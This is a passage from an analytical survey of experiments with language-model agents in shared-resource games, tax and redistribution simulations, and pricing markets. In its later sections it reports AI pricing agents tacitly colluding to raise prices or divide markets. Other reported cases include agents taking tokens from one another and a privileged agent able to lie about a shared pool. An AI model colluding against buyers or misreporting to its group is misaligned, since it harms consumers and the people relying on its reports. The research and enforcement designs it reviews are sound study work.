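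In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a harsher version of the five-agent lake. Each agent needs 7 tons a round. If its catch and savings fall short, it drops out permanently, much like the agents that ran out of energy in Zhang and Shang's worlds. A full lake yields 50 tons a round, more than the 35 the group needs. Even so, at least one agent survived to the end in only 29 of 40 runs, and all five survived in 21.

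In a second condition, the agents could also make laws. An agent writes a rule as a short computer program, the simulation tests it on a copy of the lake, and the group votes. If a majority approves, the program runs every round and can cap catches, impose fines, move savings or expel a member. With laws, 30 of 40 runs ended without starvation, up from 21. The difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after Rehm's correction for six comparisons (p = 0.21), so the improvement is promising but not firmly established.

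Laws did not help much when the lake's capacity shrank. When it fell to 65 tons, no agent starved in 2 of 40 runs with laws and 2 of 40 without. When it fell to 56 tons, no agent starved in one run with laws and in none without. A 56-ton lake yields 28 tons a round, which feeds exactly four agents, so the group had to lose a member or find food elsewhere.

Two changes to the harshest version each raised the number of successful groups from 1 to 11 of 40. One let the agents reason at length before proposing and voting, and all 11 successful groups had expelled members. The other gave the group a 100-ton treasury that it could distribute by law, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five agents. The reasoning groups seem to have expelled more agents than they needed to. If collapsed runs count as having no survivors, the reasoning groups that reached the last round had about two members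 left on average, though the lake could still feed four. With the treasury, the average was above four.

### Paying to punish and reward

GovSim's agents can do little except complain when one of them overfishes. In experiments with people, players often pay to punish those who take without contributing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do the same in a public goods game, where agents contribute to a shared pot instead of drawing from one.

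Seven agents play 15 rounds under the same contribution rules as in Seyedin and colleagues' game. Each agent gets 20 tokens per round, and contributions are multiplied by 1.6. If all seven share one pot, a contributed token returns 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, so a selfish agent gives nothing. Yet each agent ends the round 12 tokens better off if everyone gives everything than if nobody gives anything.

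Every round, the agents also choose between two groups, each with its own pot. In the sanctioning group, an agent can spend a token from a separate allowance to give another member 1 token or to take 3 away. The table shows some of the models. Those listed below GPT-4o are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Mean contribution | Choices of the sanctioning group | Contributions of 5 or less | Payoff per round |
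|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |

People in the original version of this game contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that all four ordinary models they tested contributed more than any of the reasoning models, and concluded that better reasoning alone does not bring cooperation. o1-mini often justified contributing nothing as the way to maximise its own payoff.

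The results do not establish that reasoning is the cause. o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort rose, although the high-effort figure comes from a single run. The two kinds of model also differ in many ways besides reasoning.

Higher contributions did not always bring higher earnings either. An average contribution of 12.6 would bring each agent about 47.5 tokens without any punishment, but the high-effort agents earned 37.0. Each punishment destroys four tokens, one spent by the punisher and three taken from the target, and the group lost more this way than it gained from contributing. GPT-4o's agents earned the most because they used rewards almost exclusively, and rewards move tokens between agents without destroying any. People in the original experiment punished more than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite.

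Later evidence on how reasoning affects cooperation is mixed. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which capable models failed to cooperate even when they would have lost nothing by coordinating. In Rehm's shrinking lake, however, more groups succeeded when the models used extended reasoning. One possible explanation is that careful reasoning discourages cooperation in a public goods game, where an agent loses money on each token it contributes, but encourages it in the lake, where every agent starves if the group does not change course. The models that contributed least date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

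### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems that communities had sustained, in some cases for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described eight conditions that the long-lasting systems tended to share. GovSim and Rehm's version with laws provide some of these conditions.

| Condition | GovSim | Rehm's lake with laws |
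|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Yes, five fixed users | Yes, and the group can expel members |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Informal agreements only | Agents can write them |
| Users take part in changing the rules | Informally | Yes, by majority vote |
| Monitoring of users and the resource | Free and perfect | Free and perfect |
| Penalties that start small and grow | No | Only if agents enact them |
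| A cheap way to settle disputes | Monthly discussion | Discussion and new laws |
| Outside authorities respect the users' rules | Nobody interferes | Yes, within the software's limits |
| Several layers of organisation for large systems | No | No |

The simulations probably differ most from real commons in monitoring. In a village, someone has to watch the nets, and each villager would prefer that somebody else did it. Both simulations measure every catch without error or effort, so they leave out one of the hardest parts of the problem. Groups of five also cannot show whether agreements hold among thousands of agents that never talk to one another.

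GovSim's lack of penalties matters when a member does not cooperate. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs in which the resource survived fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent nearly halved. In some runs, the group persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

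In an informal test from September 2026 with no clear limits on who could take what, five GPT-5.6 agents raced to empty a shared pool of output tokens. The blogger snats, who describes the test in *The agents, they just want to talk*, had told them to stay alive as long as possible. An oversight in the software also let the agents take tokens from each other, and in one run an agent that had started with 2,000 tokens lost 1,750 to another. These were single runs with no comparison group, and the instruction to survive may well have encouraged the grabbing.

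### An allocation rule trained on human play

Ostrom's conditions mostly concern users who govern themselves. A central allocator could instead distribute the resource by a rule that gives users a reason to restore it. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) looked for such a rule in a game played by people.

Four players share a pool of up to 200 units. Each round, the allocator divides some or all of the pool among them, and each player decides how much to return and how much to keep as earnings. Returned units grow by 40%. If each player receives 50 and returns 36, the 144 returned units grow to just over 200 and refill the pool, so everyone can keep 14 every round. A player that returns nothing keeps all 50 in that round.

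The researchers first tried three simple rules, each with 40 groups of people. One gave every player the same amount, another divided the pool in proportion to what each player had last returned, and the third averaged the two. The researchers also trained neural networks to imitate human players, then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to find an allocation policy that maximised these simulated players' total earnings. Another 40 groups of people played under that policy.

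| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds with any player active | With all four active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Average of equal and proportional | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Learned | 65% | about 36% |

Equal shares let players rely on what others returned, and the pool usually ran out. Proportional shares are too harsh, because a player that returns nothing receives nothing, has nothing to return in the next round, and is shut out permanently. The learned policy typically cut off such players for one to five rounds and then drew them back with a generous offer. Total earnings were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule, and the Gini coefficient of earnings was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. The policy's clearest advantage over the averaged rule was in earnings, since it kept all four players active in only about two more games out of 40.

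Koster and colleagues noticed that the policy shared more equally when the pool was full, and they turned this into a formula. If $R$ is the current pool and $c_i$ is what player $i$ last returned, the player receives

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

When the pool is full, $w$ is 1 and everyone gets 50. At 180 units, $w$ falls to about 0.1, and a player that returned nothing gets only 4.4. At 100 units, that player gets almost nothing. Defectors therefore get little while the pool is recovering and regain a full share once it has refilled.

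In a direct comparison, players earned about as much under this formula as under the learned policy, and inequality was lower. A retrained policy later produced somewhat higher earnings than the formula, but again with more inequality. Players still judged the formula fairer and easier to understand, and they preferred to play under it again.

The evidence for this game is strong, with thousands of participants and several rounds of testing. It is less clear whether the formula would work for AI agents, since it fits how people respond to being shut out and invited back. An agent that understood the formula could return nothing whenever the pool was full enough that the formula would still give it resources later.

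### Quotas, monitors and expulsion

Each way of protecting a commons gives somebody new power. A quota gives it to whoever sets the limit, which in Rehm's groups was the majority. Limits on catches made up almost half of all the laws proposed in those groups. In the plentiful lake, inequality among the agents was slightly lower with laws than without, though the difference could be due to chance. In Koster and colleagues' game, the allocator decided everything, and the players could neither vote nor appeal. A published formula considerably reduces the allocator's power, because the allocator cannot favour a friend without visibly breaking the formula. But if users could sell their quotas, a rich user could buy control of the whole resource.

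Monitors have power because the others act on what they report. In one of Borah's conditions, the "king", who may take whatever the others leave, also announces the size of the pool and may lie about it. Across the six models he reports in detail, the pool lasted to the end in 7 of 30 runs under an ordinary king and in 4 of 30 when the king controlled the announcement. The difference is too small to be sure of. The king was also already powerful, so a better test would give the reporting to an agent with no other privileges.

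Expulsion can save a resource by leaving it to very few users. Under the proportional rule in Koster and colleagues' experiment, the pool lasted more than 40 rounds more often than under the other simple rules, but never with all four players still active. In some games only one player was left to sustain the pool. That player had no one to cooperate with, and the whole resource depended on its decisions.

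Rehm's agents could expel one another only by majority vote, and they rarely did. Across all versions of the lake, 17% of proposed laws had a preview that named agents to be removed, but only 1.6% of these passed. In the harshest version, 91 of 118 such laws would have removed two or more agents, often including the agent that proposed the law, and only one of those 91 passed. When one agent could enact laws alone, every expulsion passed, but only 6 of 40 runs ended without starvation.

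The results depended heavily on the ballot's wording and timing. Rehm took one law from a run and asked models to vote on slightly different versions of it. Support was 8% when the preview showed a named agent leaving at once, and 55% when the same removal would take effect only in a later crisis, so that the preview showed nobody leaving. Two thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so unawareness alone does not explain the higher support. In the harshest conditions, 2.5% of agents would accept their own removal when a single added sentence appealed to self-interest, compared with 91% when it appealed to duty to the community.

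Whoever writes the ballot can therefore have more influence over who stays than any voter. This is hard to see in a record of votes, because every agent still has one vote. Requiring previews to name everyone a law could remove would limit the problem but not eliminate it, since 33% still voted for the delayed removal when the ballot named the future victim.

Agents with a treasury to share out seldom proposed expelling anyone, so most of these votes became unnecessary. In Rehm's experiment, though, the treasury was full from the start. A group that had to fill its own treasury would need to collect part of its members' catches while fish were still plentiful.

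## Taxes and transfers in simulated economies

A group that wants a treasury usually has to tax its members. Taxes can also reduce inequality between agents without anyone assigning jobs. But agents may work less if they keep less of what they earn, which leaves less to share. Whoever sets the rates therefore has to predict how the agents will respond.

### Workers and a planner that learn together

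The best-known solution for income taxes is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best marginal rate at each income, meaning the fraction of the next unit earned that goes in tax:

$$\tau = \frac{1 - G}{1 - G + a\,e}$$

Here $G$ is the value the planner places on extra money for people above that income, relative to the average person. The elasticity $e$ measures how strongly people cut their earnings when they keep less of them, and $a$ compares the income earned at that level with the number of people above it. If $G$ is 0.5, $a$ is 2 and $e$ is 0.25, the best rate is 50%. If $e$ doubles to 0.5, the best rate falls to 33%.

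The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else's income. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) dropped this assumption and had a computer search for good tax rates by trial and error. The simulated workers are neural networks but not language models. Four or ten of them move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. More skilled workers earn more per house. Another network, the planner, sets a rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner can see trades but not the workers' skill.

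Over many simulated decades, the workers learn to raise their own after-tax utility, and the planner learns to set taxes that raise social welfare. This learning is unstable because each side's best choice changes as the other adapts, and workers who face heavy taxes before they know how to earn may learn not to work at all. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the disutility of labour first and taxes later. The early taxes were mostly random, so the workers experienced many schedules before the planner began to optimise.

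The researchers gave the planner one of two objectives. The first averages the workers' utilities, giving more weight to low-income workers. The second multiplies equality by productivity, so a schedule that makes the economy 10% more equal and 5% less productive scores 4.5% higher.

In a simple economy that satisfied Saez's assumptions, the planner found nearly the same tax rates as his formula. In the grid world with four workers, it beat the Saez rates by 8% on the first objective and 12% on the second. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The economy without taxes always produced the most and was the least equal.

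Trade between workers helps explain why the formula did worse. When the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, and the prices of both fell. The two least skilled workers then lost income, although they earned far too little to pay that rate.

The learned schedule in the four-worker economy sets its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest just below and just above that range, which rewards workers for bunching their income. Under a simplified schedule that charges 50% on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10% on the rest, a worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 128 in tax. One who earns the same total as 40 in the first year and 280 in the second pays only 80. The high earners in the simulation learned to bunch their income under the learned schedule, but not under a version of the US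 federal schedule, where rates only rise with income and bunching never lowers the tax. Despite the bunching, the learned rates produced more welfare than the alternatives.

The ranking of tax schedules also depends on the objective. The Saez rates always beat the US rates on the first objective but often lost to them on the second. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking holds only if workers can respond only in the ways the simulation allows. Workers in the grid world could not hide income, for example. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to real economies, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also declines to endorse its learned policies for real policymaking.

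### Tax schedules written by a language model

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the two-level design with language models. The planner and 100 workers run on Llama-3.1-8B. Each worker has a skill level drawn from US income data and a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old founder who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. At each step, a worker chooses how many hours to work a week, from 0 to 100. Once per tax year of 128 steps, the planner may raise or lower the rate in each of seven brackets by up to 20 percentage points. The workers share the revenue equally.

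No weights change during the simulation. The models learn only from their prompts, which list past results and the best choices so far. The planner's objective is

$$\text{SWF} = \sum_i \frac{u_i}{z_i}$$

where $u_i$ is worker $i$'s utility and $z_i$ its income before tax. A worker who earns \$30,000 therefore counts four times as much as one who earns \$120,000. Utility rises with after-tax income and falls with hours worked. In the main experiment, it also falls when the language model, playing the worker, judges the taxes unsatisfactory.

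The planner did much better when workers had time to adjust. It reached 62% of the best known welfare with 8-step years, 85% with 64-step years and 90% with 128-step years, and longer years brought no further gain. In the same setup, two stronger models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, reached 97.8% and 98.2%.

Starting from either a flat tax or the US rates, the planner flattened the first four brackets and settled on a top rate 5 points lower. Welfare was 93% higher than under the US rates. It was 114% higher under a Saez-style schedule, which the researchers found by adjusting the planner's solution. Saez rates also did better than the planner's in a second test with three brackets and no satisfaction judgements. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which claims an improvement on Saez solutions.

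The 93% figure probably reflects workers' opinions of the tax schedule more than their incomes. Karten and colleagues set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that a mismatch of one bracket halves a worker's utility. A schedule that satisfies such a worker therefore doubles the worker's utility, even if hours and income stay the same. The US rates may have scored badly largely because the simulated founders and teachers disliked them.

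Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect a planner every year, after each candidate had published a platform and a tax schedule. In a run with three workers, two of them repeatedly elected each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. In a run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when a new planner found good tax rates and drifted when it did not. This frequent turnover is the opposite of the entrenchment of managers that Seyedin and colleagues observed, but there was only one run of each size, so the results are only illustrative.

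### A redistribution rule that wins votes

A planner also needs an objective, which in the two studies above came from economists. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, which predates the common-pool study, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) instead trained a rule to win votes from the people subject to it.

Four people play an investment game for ten rounds. Each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive between 2 and 10 each, with the same amount for all three. Each player decides how much to put into a fund, which grows by 60%, and a rule divides the fund among the players. Suppose the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins, and the three poor players receive 2 coins each and contribute them all. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins, and three familiar rules would divide it as follows.

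| Rule | Basis for sharing | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Equal shares let people benefit without contributing, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule encouraged everyone to contribute but preserved the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in this example gets back only half of what they put in, and real players in that position did not learn to contribute more.

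As in the common-pool study, the researchers trained the rule on networks that imitated human players. The trained rule was close to the liberal egalitarian rule, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. New groups of people then played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival, and voted on which to use for a final paid block. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their preference.

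The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against strict egalitarianism, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. The last margin was narrow, and under the most unequal endowments there was no reliable difference between the learned and liberal egalitarian rules. The learned rule also won 62.4% of votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned money for each vote they received.

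The researchers trained a second rule on simulated players that maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, that rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who formed a majority. But the rich player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. Overall, 57.2% of people preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. A rule fitted to one kind of participant can therefore fail with another, and language models may behave differently from both people and simulated players that maximise their own earnings.

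### Money that stops moving

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation of a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 language-model agents. The agents work shifts and shop, and some own businesses whose prices and wages they can change. The simulation tracks every rupee.

In some runs, the town received one tourist every two hours on average, and in others it received six an hour, or 12 times as many. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high in the busy runs, because 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each took in about three times as much. Wages were only 1.03 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance, so they made up 20% of revenue in the busy runs, compared with 90% in the quiet ones. Owners changed the price of just 0.3% of the 3,981 items on sale.

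A tax on wages would have raised almost no extra money from this boom. At a rate of 10%, it would have raised about 26,000 rupees in the quiet town and 27,000 in the busy one, whereas a 10% tax on revenue would have raised 29,000 and 134,000. These figures assume that the agents would have ignored the tax, which seems plausible because they ignored a 12-fold change in demand.

In a separate set of runs, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees, about a fifth of the median agent's wealth, to 20 randomly chosen agents. After 311 simulated one-hour pulses, the recipients still held 96.7% of the money. Two estimates of the share they spent were 3–4%, neither reliably different from zero. People typically spend 20–50% of a windfall, although human studies often cover months and this one covered 13 days. The grant failed to create demand for other agents' work, but giving the money to poor agents would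 have worked well to reduce inequality, because they would have kept it.

When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b in nine matched pairs of runs, every outcome they measured moved in a consistent direction. The Gini coefficient of wealth rose by 5.8%, median wealth fell by 22.9%, and 62% more agents moved between wealth quintiles. The gpt-oss agents' purchases and other economic actions failed about twice as often, so some of these changes may reflect errors rather than different preferences. Either way, a tax schedule tuned on one model may not suit a town that runs on another.

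Wages and prices may also have been unresponsive simply because agents called the price-setting tool only about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 actions, and nobody reminded owners that they could raise wages. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that a small change to the prompt might restore the link between demand and pay, but they did not test one.

The length of a run matters too. After two simulated weeks, agents' wealth ranks were almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. In the single run that lasted 26 weeks, the correlation fell to 0.75, and the Gini coefficient fell from 0.67 to 0.64 without any tax. Researchers who introduced a tax and measured inequality six months later could easily attribute to the tax a change that would have happened without it.

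### Incentives that work all at once

Designers usually hope that a slightly higher tax or subsidy will change behaviour slightly. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this on groups of 20 Claude Opus 4.8 agents, with predictions registered in advance. The agents repeatedly chose one of 16 positions. Position 12 paid a reward that shrank with distance, and position 0 paid a bonus representing control by a regulator. Agents also earned 1 unit for choosing the same position as their neighbours. The table shows six of the nine combinations, each with eight runs.

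| Bonus at position 0 | Reward at position 12 | Average final position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 10.6 |
| 6 | 24 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 8.4 | 0 |
| 18 | 24 | 10.6 |

Whenever the bonus exceeded the reward, every agent in every run chose position 0. When the reward was larger, most groups gathered at or near position 12. At intermediate values, where a group settled could depend on chance. With a bonus of 6 and a reward of 8.4, seven groups settled near the reward and one settled almost exactly on the target.

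Qian had planned to test a formula for how far the average would move as the payments changed. The formula requires agents to stay spread out, and they never did, so the formal result was inconclusive. In an earlier test with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, the agents stayed spread out whatever the payments were.

Qian concludes that interventions on such populations tend to change either the whole group's behaviour or no one's. The experiment supports this for identical agents with identical payoffs, but any group of identical maximisers would switch at the same threshold. Human populations respond gradually partly because people differ. The workers in Karten and colleagues' simulation also differed. They had different biographies, and founders, engineers and teachers became dissatisfied at different numbers of hours. A mixed population of agents may therefore respond more smoothly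 too.

Sudden jumps can sometimes help a planner. *Deep mechanism design* explains that a social dilemma often has one stable outcome in which everyone cooperates and another in which everyone overconsumes, and that a planner can use incentives to steer players towards the first. If agents stay in whichever outcome they start in, an early subsidy might be enough. But a planner who raises a subsidy in small steps may see no effect for a long time and give up just short of the threshold.

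Qian's second experiment shows how quickly wealth can concentrate when nobody redistributes it. Three agents bet against one another for 40 rounds, and those who backed the right outcome split the pool. Two of the agents were clones that saw identical signals, yet they ended with unequal wealth in two of the four runs that could be scored. The agents tended to bet everything, so a clone could be ruined permanently if it happened to bet differently from the other in a single round. Equal starting budgets would not prevent this. In another market, the agents differed only in the accuracy of their signals, and the most accurate one finished with at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs.

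Qian suggests smaller bets or a minimum level of wealth to keep clones in the game. A regular tax could provide that minimum. If one agent held the whole pool, a 10% wealth tax shared equally among all three agents would give each ruined agent a thirtieth of the pool to bet with. The best-informed agent would probably win it back, so the tax would have to be repeated.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is thin. *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena* audits a platform called AITRAP, where the top four agents' share of the score fell from 97.2% to 49.4% within six days in October 2026. During that time, the platform replaced tax rates of up to 98% with rates of 25–75%, and also changed the rewards for different actions and how some agents chose what to do. The audit cannot separate the effects of these changes and makes no causal claim. Its first author created the platform. Concentration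 at the very top fell even though the top tax rates were lowered, which suggests that the other changes mattered more.

### The planner's own power

A planner that sets every rate has complete control over taxation, no matter how equal the resulting incomes are. A general tax schedule limits that control somewhat, because the planner must apply the same brackets to everyone, whereas an elected allocator can exclude a single agent. Both tax simulations also return the revenue in equal shares, so the planner cannot use it to favor particular agents.

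These limits are weaker in small populations. In the four-worker economy of Zheng and colleagues, the bracket from 204 to 510 coins directly affected only the most skilled builder, so its rate was in effect a personal tax. The planner also needs a lot of information. In *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of that work, the planner could see every worker's position, income and resources.

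Karten and colleagues offer elections as one remedy, since voters can replace a planner who sets bad tax rates. But in their three-worker run, two voters used the office against the third. They also log every action so that outsiders can audit the system. This would help expose such a majority but wouldn't remove it from power.

Koster and colleagues discuss the same problem, which they call the tyranny of the majority. They suggest adding protection for minorities to the objective the AI is trained on, much as constitutions protect minorities from voters. Their rule also has no memory and treats the four players interchangeably, so it cannot penalize a player for past actions. It is simple enough to show in a chart of what the rich and poor players contribute and receive. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, concede that they cannot explain their planner's schedules intuitively. Voters who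 cannot understand a rule have to see its results before they can judge it.

Koster and colleagues also reject government by AI. They think AI should help design policies and elected people should decide whether to carry them out. This leaves the power to set the objective with whoever trains the system. Zheng and colleagues list the designer's freedom to choose any objective as an advantage of their method. In the Democratic AI experiments, players could vote only between the two rules the researchers presented.

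## Collusion among agents and rules that punish it

Most of the rules described so far are meant to make agents cooperate. But cooperation among some agents can harm everyone else, as with the cartels that could exploit an action auction. In the textbook case, a group of firms holds back supply to keep prices high.

### What collusion is worth

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each unit earns a margin (price minus cost) of 12 minus the firms' total output. If one firm makes 4 units, the other earns $q(8-q)$ from making $q$ units, which is highest at 4. Competing firms therefore settle at 4 units each. Their joint profit from a total output of $Q$ is $Q(12-Q)$, which is highest at 6, or 3 units each. But if one firm keeps to 3 units, the other earns $q(9-q)$ and does best by making 4.5.

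| Output of the two firms | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit | Buyers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 (both compete) | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 3 and 3 (both collude) | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 4.5 and 3 (first firm defects) | 20.25 | 13.5 | 28.1 |

The buyers' benefit is what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay, which here equals $Q^2/2$. Collusion raises the two firms' total profit by 4 and lowers the buyers' benefit by 14.

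A firm that defects gains 2.25 once. If its rival then competes in every later round, the defector earns 2 less per round than it would have by colluding. Collusion can therefore last without any message or agreement if each firm expects at least 1.125 further rounds (2.25/2).

Now suppose an enforcer detects collusion with probability $p$ in each round and fines each firm $S$. Colluding is worse than competing when

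$$18 - pS < 16, \qquad \text{or} \qquad pS > 2$$

The expected fine must therefore exceed 2 per round. If the enforcer detects collusion in only one round in ten, the fine must exceed 20, which is more than a colluding firm earns in a round. Smaller fines still make collusion harder to sustain. With an expected fine of 1, a firm that defects and escapes the fine gains 3.25 immediately and loses only 1 in each later round, so collusion lasts only if the firms expect at least 3.25 further rounds.

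### High prices without instructions

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) gave an early demonstration that language models can reach high prices without being told to collude. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, but they could not exchange messages. The study compared two prompts that both asked for the highest long-run profit. One added a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and the other added a reminder that a lower price usually sells more.

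Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, and the first led to profits close to those of a monopoly. To find out why, the researchers rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and ran the next step again. The agent then set a higher price, so fear of retaliation probably explains part of the result.

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. The competitive price in this market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. Under the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Under the second prompt, the average price was slightly below the competitive one, so whether collusion occurs can apparently depend on a sentence that doesn't mention it.

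Gemini Pro agents colluded in Yao and colleagues' quantity game, which is the example above with 15 in place of 12. Both agents began at the competitive output of 5. In round 2 one cut its output to 4, the other followed, and by round 5 both made 3.75, which maximises their joint profit. When the researchers made the rival increase its output to 5.625, the agent went back to 5. It returned to 3.75 once the rival cut its output to 2.5. This is the pattern of punishment and forgiveness that sustains collusion in theory, although the researchers' prompts may have encouraged it, as they did in the bidding game.

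Collusion may be harder to sustain among agents that differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly paired identical or nearly identical agents, and shows in a theoretical model that differences in patience undermine high prices. In the example above, a firm that expects only one more round would defect no matter how patient its rival is.

### A public graph of states and penalties

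When agents collude without exchanging messages, an enforcer has to infer the collusion from what they sell. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, built such an enforcer for a market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024). Two firms can each make two products, up to 100 units in total. The first firm makes product A for \$40 a unit and product B for \$50, and the second firm's costs are the reverse. In the original study, the firms tended to divide the market, each making nearly all of the product it made more cheaply.

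A public file sets out the enforcer's rules as a governance graph, which lists the states a firm can be in, the permitted moves between them and the penalty for each move. A firm starts as active and can move to a warning, then fines, then suspension. It can return to active by waiting out a penalty or changing its behaviour.

Each round, a program called the Oracle checks the firms' outputs for four signs of collusion:

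- both firms change their output in the same direction at once
- their outputs stay almost equal for several rounds
- one firm dominates a product
- a firm concentrates on one product

The Oracle uses fixed thresholds and no language model. A second program, the Controller, imposes the penalty only if the graph permits it, and records the penalty in a log that nobody can alter.

A fine is 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and at least \$200. In the two-firm example, the lowest rate would take 6.3 of a colluding firm's profit of 18, so the enforcer would have to impose it in about a third of all rounds to make collusion unprofitable. A firm earns a credit for two rounds of good behaviour and can spend it to lower its fine by one step.

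Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this system with two alternatives, one with no governance and one with a prompt that banned coordination, market division and restricting output. They ran each condition 90 times, using three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their main outcome is a collusion tier from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe). It combines concentration (how far one firm dominates a product) and specialisation (how unevenly a firm splits its output). Both count only the excess over the competitive level.

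| Measure | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in the severe tier | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Excess concentration | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Excess specialisation | 1.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average tier in all six pairings. The written prohibition lowered it from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok agents but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. Pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model, though different models may be equally patient.

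### Market division and prices

The tiers measure how the firms divide the market, not how much buyers pay. With this market's costs and demand, competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, and both products would sell for about \$63. Firms that divided the market to maximise joint profit would each make 60 units of only one product and charge \$70.

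In the original study, however, firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. That puts 85 units of each product on the market at a price of \$57.50, which is below the competitive price. This split would still count as severe collusion on the tier scale, although buyers pay less and firms earn slightly less than they would under competition.

Something similar may have happened in the new experiment. The ungoverned firms made a total profit of 79,829, which competing firms would earn in 27.6 rounds. The agents could see a rolling history of 30 rounds, so if the runs lasted at least that long, the firms made no extra profit from dividing the market. The enforcer clearly changed what the firms produced, but it is much less clear that buyers gained. Profits fell further under enforcement, but fines may account for some of the drop, so it does not show that prices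 fell.

### Warnings compared with penalties

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions do not reliably bind agents under pressure to make profits, but enforced consequences can. Their comparison favours enforcement in several ways. The Oracle punishes concentration and specialisation, and the tier scores the same two things. The notices that firms received each round also advised them to diversify across products, so some of the effect may come from the advice and not the fines. Testing the notices without fines would separate the two. The researchers chose the enforcer's settings in pilot runs, partly by how well they reduced severe market division, and tested the final version on new runs, whereas they used a single fixed text for the prohibition.

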